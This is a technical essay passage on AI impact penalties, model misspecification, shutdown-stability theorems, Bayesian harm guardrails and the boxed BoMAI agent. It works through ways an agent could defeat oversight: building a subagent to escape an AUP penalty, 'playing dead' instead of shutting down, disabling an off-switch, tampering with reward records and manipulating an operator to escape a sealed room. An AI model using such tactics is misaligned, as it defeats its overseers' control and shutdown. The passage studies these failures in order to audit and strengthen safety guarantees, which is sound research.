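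The robot builds the subagent without legs, programs it to do nothing for two turns and then act freely in pursuit of the task, and then attaches the legs. None of this changes the robot's own attainable utility. If the red button is five steps away and gives a reward of 1, the robot could still walk there for a discounted reward of $0.9^5$, or 0.59, before the subagent could interfere. Each step of the construction therefore has a penalty of zero. Afterwards the robot performs the no-op forever, which has no penalty by definition, while the subagent acts without restriction.

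Other versions of the penalty restrict the subagent more. Suppose the penalty compares the robot's attainable utility with what it would have been if the robot had done nothing from the start, and counts only gains. The robot must then keep away from the red button, because getting closer would raise its attainable utility, but the subagent can walk past the button because that brings the robot no closer. A penalty on losses can prevent some of these schemes. If there is only one pair of legs, for example, the robot can't give them to an independent subagent without losing its own ability to reach the button. But it can give them to a subagent that would go to the button if ordered to, and then never give the order.

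Armstrong's general point applies even without subagents. The penalty is based on what the agent could do in future, so the agent can reduce it by restricting its own future actions. For example, a robot that makes itself unable to turn while walking can go past the red button without becoming more able to step on it.

Turner regarded this as the main open problem in measuring impact, and proposed replacing the auxiliary rewards with the agent's own task reward. A subagent that helps with the task would then raise the quantity used to compute the penalty. Armstrong replied with another construction, in which the robot programs the subagent to hold the robot back for one turn and then pursue the task if it is finished on time. If the subagent is finished a turn late, it starts on the task at once. Continuing to build and pausing for a turn then have the same value, so the penalty for continuing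 is zero.

An auditor can distinguish this problem from a missing route by recalculating the penalty with the true transition probabilities. For the program in H, the penalty for sending rises from 0 to 8.1. For the robot that builds the subagent, the penalty stays at 0 because the robot already predicts everything correctly. Improving its model could make the problem worse, because the robot must predict the subagent's behaviour precisely to keep its own attainable utility from changing.

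## Bounding the error when the model is close to the truth

An auditor may know that an estimate of power is too low without knowing by how much. If every transition probability in the model is close to the true one, the *simulation lemma* limits the error. Kearns and Singh introduced it in 2002 to study how agents should explore. Examples without a cited source are again invented, with a discount factor of 0.9 unless stated otherwise.

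### The simulation bound

The lemma measures closeness by *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities that two distributions assign to each next state. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no outcome in common. Suppose the model and the true environment have the same states, actions and rewards, and the rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$. Suppose also that for every action in every state, the model's distribution over next states is within total variation distance $\varepsilon$ of the true one.

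Let $\Delta$ be the largest error in attainable utility in any state. The model can misjudge the value of an action in two ways:

- It puts up to $\varepsilon$ of the probability on the wrong next states. Attainable utility lies between 0 and $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, so this changes the expected value by at most $\varepsilon R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$.
- It assigns the wrong attainable utility to the next states themselves, which adds at most $\Delta$.

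Both errors concern the next step, so discounting multiplies them by $\gamma$:

$$|Q^*_R(s,a) - \hat Q^*_R(s,a)| \le \gamma\Big(\frac{\varepsilon R_{\max}}{1-\gamma} + \Delta\Big).$$

Attainable utility is the largest of these action values, so its error $\Delta$ cannot exceed the right-hand side either. Solving for $\Delta$ gives

$$\Delta \le \frac{\gamma\varepsilon R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The same bound applies to each $Q^*_R(s,a)$. Each term of the AUP penalty compares two such values, so its error is at most twice this bound. For POWER, the factor $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$ changes the bound to $\varepsilon R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$.

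With $R_{\max} = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, attainable utility can be off by up to 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 10, and POWER by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Once $\varepsilon$ reaches about 0.11, the bound on attainable utility is 10, the full width of the scale, so it rules out no error. A higher discount factor loosens the bound. At 0.996, the default in *Conservative Agency*, the bound rules out no error once $\varepsilon$ reaches about 0.004.

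Part of this weakness comes from the proof. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the usual argument lets the model misplace a fresh $\varepsilon$ of probability at every step, until the total exceeds all the probability there is. They track how much the two distributions still overlap. After $t$ steps of the same policy, the overlap is at least $(1-\varepsilon)^t$. Written in terms of total variation, and with the rewards known exactly, their bound is

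$$R_{\max}\Big(\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)}\Big).$$

The proof is for a fixed policy, but the bound also holds for attainable utility, because the best policy in either environment loses at most this much when it runs in the other.

| $\varepsilon$ | Usual bound | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 4.74 |
| 0.11 | 10 | 5 |
| 1 | 90 | 9 |

No smaller bound is possible without further assumptions. The error equals the bound in the earlier example, where the operator switches the program off with probability 0.1 after each step. The true attainable utility was 5.26 and the model gave 10, so the error was 4.74.

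### Applying the bound to a missing route

For the program in H, the true distribution after "send" puts all its probability on N, while the model's puts it all on H. Omitting a single route therefore makes $\varepsilon$ equal to 1. Rewards in that example go up to 10, so attainable utility lies between 0 and 100. The usual bound is 900, the tight bound is 90, and the actual error is 81. The tight bound is close to the actual error, but it would hold for almost any model because it excludes only an error in the current state's reward, which the agent already knows.

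A route that rarely works can also cause a large error. Suppose "send" succeeds with probability 0.01 and otherwise leaves the program in H, while the model still gives it no chance. Now $\varepsilon$ is only 0.01, but the program can keep trying. Its true attainable utility $V$ satisfies

$$V = 1 + 0.9\,(0.01 \times 100 + 0.99V),$$

which gives about 17.4 instead of the model's 10. The usual bound allows an error of 9 and the tight one 8.3, so the error of 7.4 is close to the worst case.

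The bounds are too wide to help much in checking a penalty. The true AUP penalty for the reliable version of "send" was 8.1. For a model accurate to within $\varepsilon = 0.01$ everywhere, the usual bound guarantees only that the error in such a penalty is at most 18. Guaranteeing an error below 0.81, a tenth of the penalty, would require $\varepsilon$ to be at most 0.00045.

It is also hard to show that $\varepsilon$ is small, because it is the largest error over all states and actions, while learning from data mostly reduces the average error over those the agent visits. An auditor who tries "send" 299 times in a faithful test copy and never sees a transition out of H can be 95% confident that the action's chance of success is below 1%. This bounds the probability of only one outcome of one action in one state, and the bound doesn't apply to the real environment if the copy has no network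 connection.

### False models that give exact values

The error can be small even when $\varepsilon$ is large. Suppose "send" leads to network $N_1$, but the model predicts $N_2$. The two distributions don't overlap, so $\varepsilon = 1$. If the auxiliary reward is 10 per step on both networks and the program stays permanently on whichever one it reaches, the model still gives the correct attainable utilities and penalty.

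In *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) study when a false model is good enough in this sense. They start with a set of policies and a set of functions that assign a number to each state. For a policy $\pi$ and a function $v$, one step of planning computes the expected immediate reward plus $\gamma$ times the expected value of $v$ at the next state. Two models are *value equivalent* for these sets if they give the same result for every policy and function in them, from every state.

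Applied to the AUP penalty, the idea gives an exact test. For each auxiliary reward $R_i$, and for every state and action, the model must satisfy

$$\sum_{s'} \hat T(s'\mid s,a)\,V^*_{R_i}(s') = \sum_{s'} T(s'\mid s,a)\,V^*_{R_i}(s').$$

If the true attainable utilities solve the model's planning equation, the model's attainable utilities and action values are exact, because that equation has only one solution. If the true utilities don't satisfy the equation for some action, at least one of the model's values is wrong.

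The test shows that omitting a route from the model adds no error to the estimate only if, for every auxiliary reward, the attainable utility is the same where the route actually leads as where the model predicts it leads. The designer therefore needs auxiliary rewards that meet this condition. The next table applies three auxiliary rewards to the program in H, whose model still predicts that "send" does nothing.

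| Reward per step in H and N | $V^*(H)$ in the model | True $V^*(H)$ | Penalty for "send" in the model | True penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 and 1 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 81 |
| 1 and 10 | 10 | 91 | 0 | 8.1 |

The false model is exact under the first reward, but only because that reward does not distinguish H from N, so a penalty based on it would never deter the program from sending. With the second reward, staying in H is the best policy, so the model gets attainable utility right. It still gets the penalty wrong, because the penalty also depends on the value of an action that the best policy avoids. The third reward is the one from the original example, where the model gets both quantities wrong.

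Adding auxiliary rewards makes the test harder to pass. If there are $|S|$ states, the next-state distribution for one action in one state has $|S|-1$ free probabilities, and each auxiliary reward imposes one equation on them. Each reward removes one degree of freedom unless its equation follows from the others, so a few rewards still allow many false models, while $|S|-1$ independent rewards allow only the true distribution. Grimm and colleagues prove more generally that, for the set of all policies and all functions, a class has no value-equivalent models unless it contains the true one. A misspecified class therefore contains no model that is right for every purpose. POWER averages over a continuous range of rewards, so a false model cannot have the right action values for all of them, although its errors might cancel in the average.

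### Training a model for one task

Researchers developed value equivalence to help agents with limited capacity. Grimm and colleagues collected data with random actions and learned two kinds of restricted model from it, one chosen by maximum likelihood, which minimizes the average KL divergence from the truth, and the other by how well it reproduced planning steps for a selected set of functions. They then planned with each model and ran the resulting policies in the real environment. In a gridworld with four rooms and in a simple catching game, the value-equivalent models' policies did better at every capacity, especially when capacity was low. The paper also proves that maximum likelihood can miss a value-equivalent model that the class contains. An agent that settles on the hypothesis closest in KL divergence might therefore pass over a false model that would have given exact attainable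 utilities.

But a model that fits the task may not fit the auxiliary rewards. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) requires only that the model give the right long-run value for every policy in a set. If the set contains all deterministic policies, the best policy in the model is also best in the real environment. Such a model can ignore anything that affects no policy's value. Suppose the program's task gives the same reward at home and on the network. A model trained only on that task may then describe network access incorrectly or leave it out. The agent can't rely on this model to predict an auxiliary reward that is higher on the network, because that prediction depends on network access.

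The MuZero algorithm plans with a learned model. The same paper argues that, under mild assumptions, MuZero's training objective is an upper bound on the error in these long-run values. To compute an AUP penalty with such a model, a designer would also have to train it on the auxiliary rewards and on policies that pursue them.

Omitting even one policy from the set can remove the guarantee. Grimm and colleagues consider a model that is right for every deterministic policy except one. If that policy is the only optimal one, planning in the model can miss it. The program's model has this fault because it is right about never sending but wrong about sending at once, which is the best policy under the original auxiliary reward.

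Value equivalence does not help with empowerment, because empowerment does not use rewards. A model that merged the two networks could give every attainable utility exactly and still omit the program's influence over which network it reaches.

### Comparing environments with different states

The simulation bound assumes that the model and the truth have the same states. A model that omits N violates this assumption, although an auditor can add N as a state that no action reaches. *Bisimulation* compares the environments without requiring them to have the same states. Two states are bisimilar if they have the same rewards and each action leads from both, with the same probabilities, to bisimilar states. The names of the states and the number of copies of each don't matter.

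Few real states match a model's states exactly, so researchers turned bisimulation into a distance. Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes*, define the distance between a state $s$ in one environment and a state $s'$ in another by

$$d(s,s') = \max_a \Big\{|R_1(s,a) - R_2(s',a)| + \gamma\,W_d\big(P_1(\cdot\mid s,a),\,P_2(\cdot\mid s',a)\big)\Big\}.$$

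Here $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the transition probabilities, and $W_d$ is the *Wasserstein distance*, the least total movement of probability between states needed to turn one distribution into the other. Each movement counts as the probability moved times the distance $d$ between the states. The definition of $d$ is recursive, but one can compute $d$ by starting with zero everywhere and applying the formula repeatedly. Each application multiplies the remaining error by at most $\gamma$.

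*On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) shows that the distance within one environment is, up to a scale factor, the value of a two-player game. One player chooses actions to maximize the difference in reward between two states, and the other chooses how to pair up the possible next states of those two states to keep the difference small.

Tao and colleagues prove that the attainable utilities of two states differ by at most their bisimulation distance $d(s,s')$. They also show that if the environments share their states and rewards, the distance between a state and its counterpart is at most $\gamma\varepsilon\bar R/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\bar R$ is the largest difference in reward between any two states. Together these results give the simulation bound, so the bound from the bisimulation distance is at least as tight.

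The program's model can now consist of the single state H. Write $\hat H$ for that state, to distinguish it from the real H. The real N pays 10 a step for ever and $\hat H$ pays 1, so

$$d(N,\hat H) = 9 + 0.9\,d(N,\hat H) = 90.$$

The real H gives the same reward as $\hat H$, but sending leads to N, so $d(H,\hat H) = 0.9 \times 90 = 81$. This is exactly the error in attainable utility, whereas the usual simulation bound was 900. For the two networks with equal rewards, the distance between $N_1$ and $N_2$ is zero, so the wrong destination adds nothing.

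The distance depends on the reward function, so an auditor has to calculate it separately for each auxiliary reward. Each term of the AUP penalty is off by at most twice the distance for its reward. The auditor also needs a description of the true environment, which could be used to calculate the true penalty directly. The distance is therefore most useful for comparing a trusted model with one that takes less compute, or a test environment with the one where the system will run.

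### Will the agent still shut down?

Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, use a bisimulation distance to make such a comparison. They ask whether an agent that shuts down in one environment will also shut down in a similar one. They treat resistance to shutdown as the most important kind of power-seeking, because an agent that cannot act has no power.

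The *safe states* are a chosen set of states, such as being switched off, that the agent can never leave once it has entered them. In a known environment, a policy is close to optimal if it falls less than some amount $\eta$ short of attainable utility in every state. The environment is safe if every such policy reaches a safe state within $N$ steps on average, from any starting state.

Their distance is the one defined above with a different weight on rewards. The version used here is $1-\gamma$ times as large, so it never exceeds 1 when rewards are between 0 and 1. To compare whole environments, they find each state's closest counterpart in the other environment and take the largest of the resulting distances.

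Their Theorem 5.7 says that for every environment that is safe in this sense there is a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 with the following property. A second environment is also safe, with $N+1$ steps instead of $N$ and $\eta/2$ instead of $\eta$, provided that

- the distance between the two environments is less than $\delta$, and
- in the second environment, every state outside the safe set is more than $\sqrt\delta$ away from every state inside it.

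The second requirement, the *isolation condition*, ensures in the proof that small distances between states imply transition probabilities that differ by at most $\sqrt\delta$. The expected time to shutdown then changes by at most one step if $\delta$ is small enough.

The required distance $\delta$ can be very small. Suppose an agent has a single working state and shuts down from it with probability 0.01 at each step, and so takes about 100 steps on average. To keep the average from rising by more than one step, that probability must not fall by more than about 0.0001. The proof limits the fall to $\sqrt\delta$, so guaranteeing this requires $\delta$ to be about one hundred-millionth. Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that the permitted changes may be too small for any reasonable control scheme to achieve. Checking the distance also takes a lot of computation, which in the worst case grows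 slightly faster than the fifth power of the number of states when both environments are the same size.

The theorem concerns what agents do, and an estimate of their power can be badly wrong even when the theorem applies. Suppose the program has a third action, "stop", which switches it off from either H or N. Its task gives a reward of 1 per step once it is off and 0 before then. H and N are then bisimilar for the task, and a model without N is at distance zero from the truth. Near-optimal agents soon choose "stop" in both environments, as the theorem implies. Now suppose an auxiliary reward is 1 per step in H, 10 in N and 0 when the program is off. The attainable utility of H is then 10 under the model, but its true value is still 91.

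### Playing dead

Without the isolation condition, the theorem is false. Gunter and colleagues' Theorem 5.10 starts with a safe environment that has one shutdown state, which gives no reward. They add a state that closely resembles it, and every transition that led to shutdown now leads to the new state. There, one action gives a tiny reward and a tiny chance of escape to a state from which the agent can get more reward. They call this "playing dead", after similar behaviour by digital organisms in simulations of evolution.

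The change in distance can be arbitrarily small, yet no agent, near-optimal or otherwise, can reach the real shutdown state, because nothing leads there any more. The example therefore shows that two environments can be almost indistinguishable by this distance even when only one has a working off-switch. It does not show that an agent would choose to fake its shutdown when a real one was available.

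Such an imitation barely affects attainable utility. Suppose a program can be off or merely asleep, and that while asleep it wakes with probability 0.001 at each step into a state that pays 1 a step for ever. The attainable utility of being off is 0. The attainable utility $V$ of being asleep satisfies

$$V = 0.9\,(0.001 \times 10 + 0.999V),$$

which gives about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 10. A model that treats sleep as shutdown is wrong by less than 1% of the scale. But the program wakes after 1,000 steps on average, which would be about 17 minutes if each step took a second.

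An auditor can detect the difference by using a higher discount factor. At 0.9999, the attainable utility of being asleep is about 91% of the maximum. But the usual simulation bound is then vacuous for any $\varepsilon$ above about 0.0001, so a discount factor high enough to reveal the waking leaves the auditor with almost no guarantee about the rest of the model.

A model that merges sleep with shutdown cannot satisfy both conditions of the theorem when $\delta$ is below 1/4. To be close to the truth, the model's single "off" state must be within $\delta$ of both the real off state and the real sleeping state. By the triangle inequality, these two real states are less than $2\delta$ apart, so merging them looks harmless. But the isolation condition rules this case out, because it requires them to be more than $\sqrt\delta$ apart, and $2\delta$ is less than $\sqrt\delta$ for any $\delta$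 below 1/4. With $\delta = 0.0001$, for example, the distance would have to be both below 0.0002 and above 0.01.

The condition applies to the second environment, which here is the real one, so an auditor cannot verify it by inspecting a model that does not include sleep. The auditor needs an independent list of the states in which the program is inactive but could resume, including those in which another process could restart it.

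### Agents with a fixed policy

Near-optimality is a strong assumption, and a language model doesn't choose the best action for a known reward. Gunter and colleagues' second result, Theorem 6.5, applies to systems whose policy is fixed. In their description of a language model, a state includes the *embedding* of the current input, the list of numbers that represents the input inside the network. The state may also include facts about the world that the network does not receive. The actions are the *tokens*, or pieces of text, that the network can produce. They require that a small change in the embedding change the token probabilities by only a limited amount.

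Safety is now the probability that the system eventually reaches a safe state. If the environment changes a little, this probability can jump up but cannot suddenly fall. For sufficiently small changes, the fall is less than the size of the change multiplied by

$$\frac{1}{1-\lambda}\Big(1 + \frac{1}{1-\lambda}\Big)\,|S_{\text{safe}}|,$$

where $|S_{\text{safe}}|$ is the number of safe states. The number $\lambda$ is the largest eigenvalue of the transition matrix for the states from which shutdown is possible but has not yet happened. It is close to 1 if the system tends to remain in those states for a long time. The size of the change adds up all the changes in transition probabilities, plus a term for how far the embeddings have moved.

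If $\lambda = 0.99$ and there is one safe state, the multiplier is 10,100. To guarantee that the probability of shutdown falls by no more than 0.01, the total change must be below about one millionth, and possibly smaller still, because the theorem holds only for small enough changes, with no stated threshold. Playing dead would be too large a change, because redirecting a transition that has probability 1 from shutdown to an imitation changes the transition probabilities by a total of 2, however similar the two states are. The same is true of a missing route such as "send".

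This version is more practical because testers can estimate the probability of shutdown by running the system many times in a sandbox. They can also measure how far the embeddings in deployment are from those in testing. Gunter and colleagues expect that distance to grow as models become better at distinguishing deployment from testing, which would weaken the guarantee for the most capable systems.

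Both theorems also use a narrow definition of safety. An agent that resists shutdown for a while and does harm in the meantime still counts as safe if it shuts down eventually. So does an agent that has a small chance of shutting down at every step whatever it does. If that chance is $1/N$, every policy reaches shutdown within about $N$ steps on average.

Gunter and colleagues also consider agents that are unsure which environment they are in. They suggest combining all the environments the agent thinks possible into one large Markov decision process, in which the agent does not know its own location. They note that these environments must include the real one. An agent with a misspecified model class therefore cannot use this construction.

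## Checking whether a safety proof assumes a true hypothesis

Many proofs about power and safety, like Gunter and colleagues' construction for uncertain agents, assume that the real environment is in the model class, often in one line of the setup. If the model class is misspecified, such a proof may guarantee nothing, or it may remain valid but describe the agent's model instead of the world. Working through the proof shows which is the case. Examples without a cited source are again invented, and the discount factor is 0.9.

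### How to audit a proof

1. Write down the theorem and all its conditions. For each probability, expectation and value, note whether it refers to the true environment, to a single model or to the agent's mixture of models.
2. Find the step that uses the true environment's presence in the class. Typical signs are the condition $w(\mu) > 0$, where $\mu$ is the true environment and $w$ the prior, a division by $w(\mu)$, or a claim that predictions converge to the truth. If the proof has no prior, look for whatever ties its quantities to the real environment.
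3. Set $w(\mu)$ to zero and rework that step.
4. See which lines of the proof survive, and which environment they describe.

A theorem by Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, makes a good first case. Their agent sometimes lets a human mentor choose its actions for a whole episode. The probability $p_i$ that it does so in episode $i$ is a constant $\eta$ times the information it expects to gain, up to a maximum of 1. The theorem limits how much help the agent needs:

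$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\sum_i p_i^2\Big] \le \frac{\eta\,\text{Ent}(w)}{w(\mu)\,w(\pi^h)}.$$

Here $\pi^h$ is the mentor's policy, which the agent is also uncertain about, and $\text{Ent}(w)$ is the entropy of the prior, a measure of the agent's initial uncertainty.

The division by $w(\mu)$ comes from the first step of the proof. An expectation under the agent's mixture is a weighted sum over all the environments and mentor policies the agent considers. None of the terms is negative, so the sum is at least as large as the term for the true pair. The remaining steps show that the expected total under the mixture is at most $\eta\,\text{Ent}(w)$, because the agent's expected information gain cannot exceed its initial uncertainty.

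If $w(\mu) = 0$, the first step shows only that a non-negative sum is at least zero. The remaining steps are still valid, but they describe the agent's own expectations. Suppose each episode includes a fair coin toss, the agent knows the mentor's policy, and its only hypotheses are that heads has probability 1/4 or 3/4. With even prior odds, it expects the total of $p_i^2$ to be at most $0.69\eta$. The actual total is infinite because, as described earlier, the odds return to even infinitely often. Each time they do, the agent expects the next toss to be informative, and $p_i$ returns to about $0.13\eta$ (if $\eta$ is small enough to keep this below 1).

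### Learning the AUP penalty without a model

The proof in *Conservative Agency* that AUP converges has no prior over environments. The agent uses *Q-learning*, which keeps a table with an estimate for every action in every state. After taking action $a$ in state $s$ and arriving in $s'$, the agent moves its estimate $Q_i(s,a)$ part of the way towards $R_i(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_i(s',a')$.

Watkins and Dayan proved in 1992 that these estimates converge to the optimal values. The penalty adds up $n$ differences between two such values, so once every estimate is within $\varepsilon/(2n)$ of its limit, the penalty is within $\varepsilon$ of its own. The scaled penalty and the agent's final values then converge too. Turner and colleagues assume that

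- there are finitely many states and actions;
- the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often;
- the learning rates have an infinite sum, but their squares have a finite one;
- the scale that divides the penalty converges to a positive number.

The table and the repeated trials take the place of a true hypothesis. Each entry is separate, so the table can hold the true values whatever they are, and continued trials correct any wrong entry because the next states come from the real environment. The program in H would learn the true penalty of 8.1 for sending even without being told about N, provided it could add an entry for N on arrival.

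To learn this, the program would have to send repeatedly, and someone would have to return it to H each time. The agents in the gridworld experiments practised for 6,000 episodes, with random actions in the first 4,000. As with R-MAX, such practice would be safe only in an isolated copy.

The table's states must also determine what happens next. For the program that needs a password to send, a table with one entry per action for H is not enough. If the program's behaviour stays fixed and it has the password for half of its attempts, Q-learning still converges, but to the same wrong penalty as before, about 7.4.

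If there are too many states for a table, designers use a neural network or another function whose parameters many states share. The proof does not cover this case, and the estimates can grow without limit even if the function can represent the true values. The standard example has two states with estimated values $w$ and $2w$. All rewards are zero, the first state leads to the second, and the second leads back to itself, so $w = 0$ gives the true values. Suppose $w$ starts at 1 and the learning rate is 0.1. An update in the first state moves its estimate towards $0.9 \times 2w$ and multiplies $w$ by 1.08, while an update in the second multiplies it by 0.96. If the agent updates both states equally often, $w$ reaches about 37 after 100 pairs of updates and keeps growing.

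Shared parameters can also reintroduce the problem of a missing route. If the function gives H and N the same value, sending and doing nothing appear to lead to equally good states, so the penalty for sending is zero however much the program practises.

The convergence proof needs no model and applies to the model-free agent in *Conservative Agency*. In the tests, that agent disabled its off-switch unless $\lambda$ was too high for it to complete its task. The agents that passed the off-switch test were planners with perfect models.

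### Power-seeking in a false model

The theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* describe which actions are best when the environment is fixed but the reward function can vary. Turner and colleagues take any reward function and consider every way to rearrange its rewards among the states. One action "tends" to be optimal compared with another if at least as many rearrangements favour it as favour the other.

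Suppose an agent maximises its average reward over the long run. It can switch itself off permanently, or go to a room and then settle permanently in one of two places, B or C. These three outcomes have different rewards, which can be ranked in six ways. Being off ranks highest in two of them, so going to the room is best in the other four. If the room led to ten such places, switching off would be best in one ranking in eleven.

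Their results make this precise:

- If the options at one state include a copy of the options at another, the first state has at least as much POWER under most rearrangements.
- Under further conditions on which states each action can reach, an action that keeps more options open tends to be optimal at every discount factor.
- An agent that maximises average reward tends to end up in the larger of two similar sets of lasting outcomes. Shutdown is a single lasting outcome, so such agents tend to avoid it if they can reach others.

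The theorems involve no learning or prior, so there is no prior weight on the true environment to set to zero. They depend on the true environment through the word "optimal", because a policy is optimal only for a particular transition function. An agent that plans in a model follows a policy that is optimal for the model's transitions, so an auditor has to look for symmetries in the model to predict the agent's behaviour. The theorems then describe what the agent will tend to do, but any POWER in them is power as estimated in the model.

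If the agent's model omits C, the room and shutdown each offer one lasting outcome in the model, so the agent stops in three of the six arrangements instead of two. If the model includes both places but the room really has only one, the agent still goes to the room in four of the six. It is then seeking estimated power but gains no more actual choice than it would by stopping.

In the program's model in H, "send" and the no-op have the same effect, so the theorems predict no preference between them. This doesn't show that the program is safe, because it will still send for a task reward of 0.05. A false model can also remove the tendency to avoid shutdown. For example, a program has no reason to avoid wiping its own code if it keeps running afterward in all of its models.

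The theorems also cover only optimal policies in finite Markov decision processes, and they require exact symmetries. If a learned model gives an event probability 0.49 in one room and 0.51 in an otherwise identical room, it is possible that neither room's options contain a copy of the other's. Turner and colleagues leave "almost similar" sets of outcomes to future work. They also give an environment in which seeking POWER is suboptimal for most reward functions. This can happen because POWER is an average, so large gains under a few reward functions can outweigh small losses under many.

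### A bound on the probability of harm

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) make the assumption explicit. They study a guardrail that blocks actions that are too likely to cause harm. Nobody knows the true theory, so they bound the probability of harm under it from above, using theories that are still plausible and predict a high risk of harm.

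Let $i^*$ be the true theory and $P(i^*)$ its prior probability. If the data come from $i^*$, the reciprocal of its posterior probability does not increase on average. The chance that this reciprocal ever grows by a factor of $1/\delta$ is therefore at most $\delta$. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, the posterior of the true theory never falls below $\delta P(i^*)$. This holds even if the agent's own actions affect which data it sees.

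Proposition 4.3 follows almost immediately. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for every action and at all times,

$$P(\text{harm}\mid i^*,Z) \le \sup_i \frac{P(i\mid Z)\,P(\text{harm}\mid i,Z)}{\delta\,P(i^*)}.$$

The true theory is one of the theories $i$ on the right-hand side. Its posterior is at least $\delta P(i^*)$, so its term is at least as large as the left-hand side. The bound can be very loose. If $\delta = 0.05$ and $P(i^*) = 0.01$, dividing by $\delta P(i^*)$ multiplies each term by 2,000. A theory with a posterior of 5% that predicts a 1% risk of harm then raises the bound to 1, which rules nothing out.

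Proposition 4.4 leads to a tighter bound. Theories are ranked by posterior probability, and a theory is retained if its posterior is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined posterior of itself and all the theories ranked above it. If $\alpha < \delta P(i^*)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true theory is retained at all times, because the combined posterior never exceeds 1 and a posterior of $\delta P(i^*)$ is therefore always enough. The highest risk that any retained theory predicts is then an upper bound on the true risk, without the factor of 2,000. With the same numbers, $\alpha$ must be below 0.0005.

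If the true theory has prior zero, the denominator in Proposition 4.3 is zero. For Proposition 4.4, $\alpha$ would have to be negative, but it must be positive, so no cut-off works. Keeping every theory in the class would not help, because the class does not contain the true one.

Suppose that reaching N counts as harm for the program in H. When the program has two models, with weights of 0.999 and 0.001, $\alpha$ must be below 0.00005. The second model easily qualifies, so the guardrail estimates the risk of sending as 1 and blocks it before the program has seen any reports. If the second model is missing, the guardrail estimates the risk as 0 and lets the program send.

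More data doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a lever works only when a light is on, and does harm whenever it works. The guardrail's hundred theories all ignore the light and give the lever a fixed success probability of 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, each with a prior of 0.01. After 1,000 pulls with 100 successes, and with $\alpha = 0.0004$, the retained theories run from 0.07 to 0.13, so the guardrail bounds the risk of harm at 0.13. If its threshold is 0.2, it allows every pull, including those with the light on, when harm is certain. If the light made no difference, 0.13 would be a correct and fairly tight bound on the true risk of 0.1. With more data, the guardrail bounds only the risk predicted by the theories closest to the truth in KL divergence.

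A theory can also predict the observations correctly but be wrong about harm. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory about the harm that occurs with one about the harm that the system records. The two make the same predictions until the recording fails, after which the theory about records fits the data better. They suggest counting tampering with the records as harm. With a small enough $\alpha$, both theories are very likely to remain in the set until the first failure, so the guardrail may be able to prevent that failure.

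The paper's experiments always included the true theory. An agent chose among ten options whose rewards depended on a hidden list of ten binary digits, and an episode ended in an "explosion" if the reward exceeded a threshold. The guardrail considered all 1,024 possible lists. With a small $\alpha$, it blocked almost every action. With a large $\alpha$, it usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion. Under the uniform prior, a guarantee with $\delta = 0.05$ requires an $\alpha$ below about 0.00005, which is at the cautious end of the range. The paper lists bounds based on partial theories as an open problem. Such bounds might not need positive weight on a single complete and correct model.

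### BoMAI and omissions that are meant to make it safe

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) presents an agent whose safety depends on a route being absent from its model. The agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), is the one with the human mentor from the first example. It runs on a computer in a sealed room, where a separate human operator reads its text and types in replies and rewards. BoMAI maximises only the reward for the current episode. Opening the door ends the episode, so its rewards are already fixed by the time it could affect the outside world, and power over that world is useless for its goal.

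BoMAI has to learn this fact, but it may not be able to learn it from its data. It plans with its single most probable world-model, and two very different models may fit the past equally well, one in which the reward is what the operator types and another in which it is the contents of a certain memory cell in the computer. If BoMAI plans with the memory model, it might try to trick the operator into starting an outside process that later tampers with the cell.

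Cohen and colleagues call a world-model *benign* if its rewards match some feature of the real world that the current episode's actions cannot affect through the outside world. A benign model may still represent the outside world, but it includes no path from BoMAI's actions through that world to the same episode's rewards.

The prior penalises memory used during an episode, in order to favour benign models. Each world-model is a program with unlimited memory between episodes but only $\ell$ memory cells during one, and its prior weight contains the factor $\beta^\ell$, where $\beta$ is between 0 and 1. A model can avoid using these cells for the outside world by treating that world as frozen during the episode and updating it afterwards.

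The *space assumption* is that every sufficiently accurate model that is not benign needs more cells than the true environment. Under this assumption, the eventual-benignity theorem shows that as $\beta$ approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only benign models approaches 1. The proof has three parts:

- BoMAI's most probable model eventually becomes as accurate as required.
- With a small enough $\beta$, this model very probably ends up using no more cells than the true environment.
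- By the space assumption, an accurate model of that size is benign.

The accuracy guarantee and the limit on model size both require $w(\mu) > 0$, meaning that the prior gives the true environment some weight. If the true environment is missing, BoMAI may never find an accurate model, and its models may keep growing. With $\beta = 0.01$, each extra memory cell lowers the log prior by 4.6. A cell that raises the log-likelihood by only 0.01 per episode offsets that penalty after about 460 episodes. Without the size limit, the theorem no longer excludes models that use a lot of memory to represent the outside world.

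The safety result can also fail when the true environment is in the class. Suppose a model that is not benign makes the same predictions as the true environment but uses three fewer cells. With $\beta = 0.01$, the memory factor in its prior is a million times larger than the true environment's. More data cannot reduce this advantage, because both models predict the same observations, and a smaller $\beta$ increases it. BoMAI may then seek influence outside the room to raise its reward, and checking the accuracy of its past predictions would not reveal the problem.

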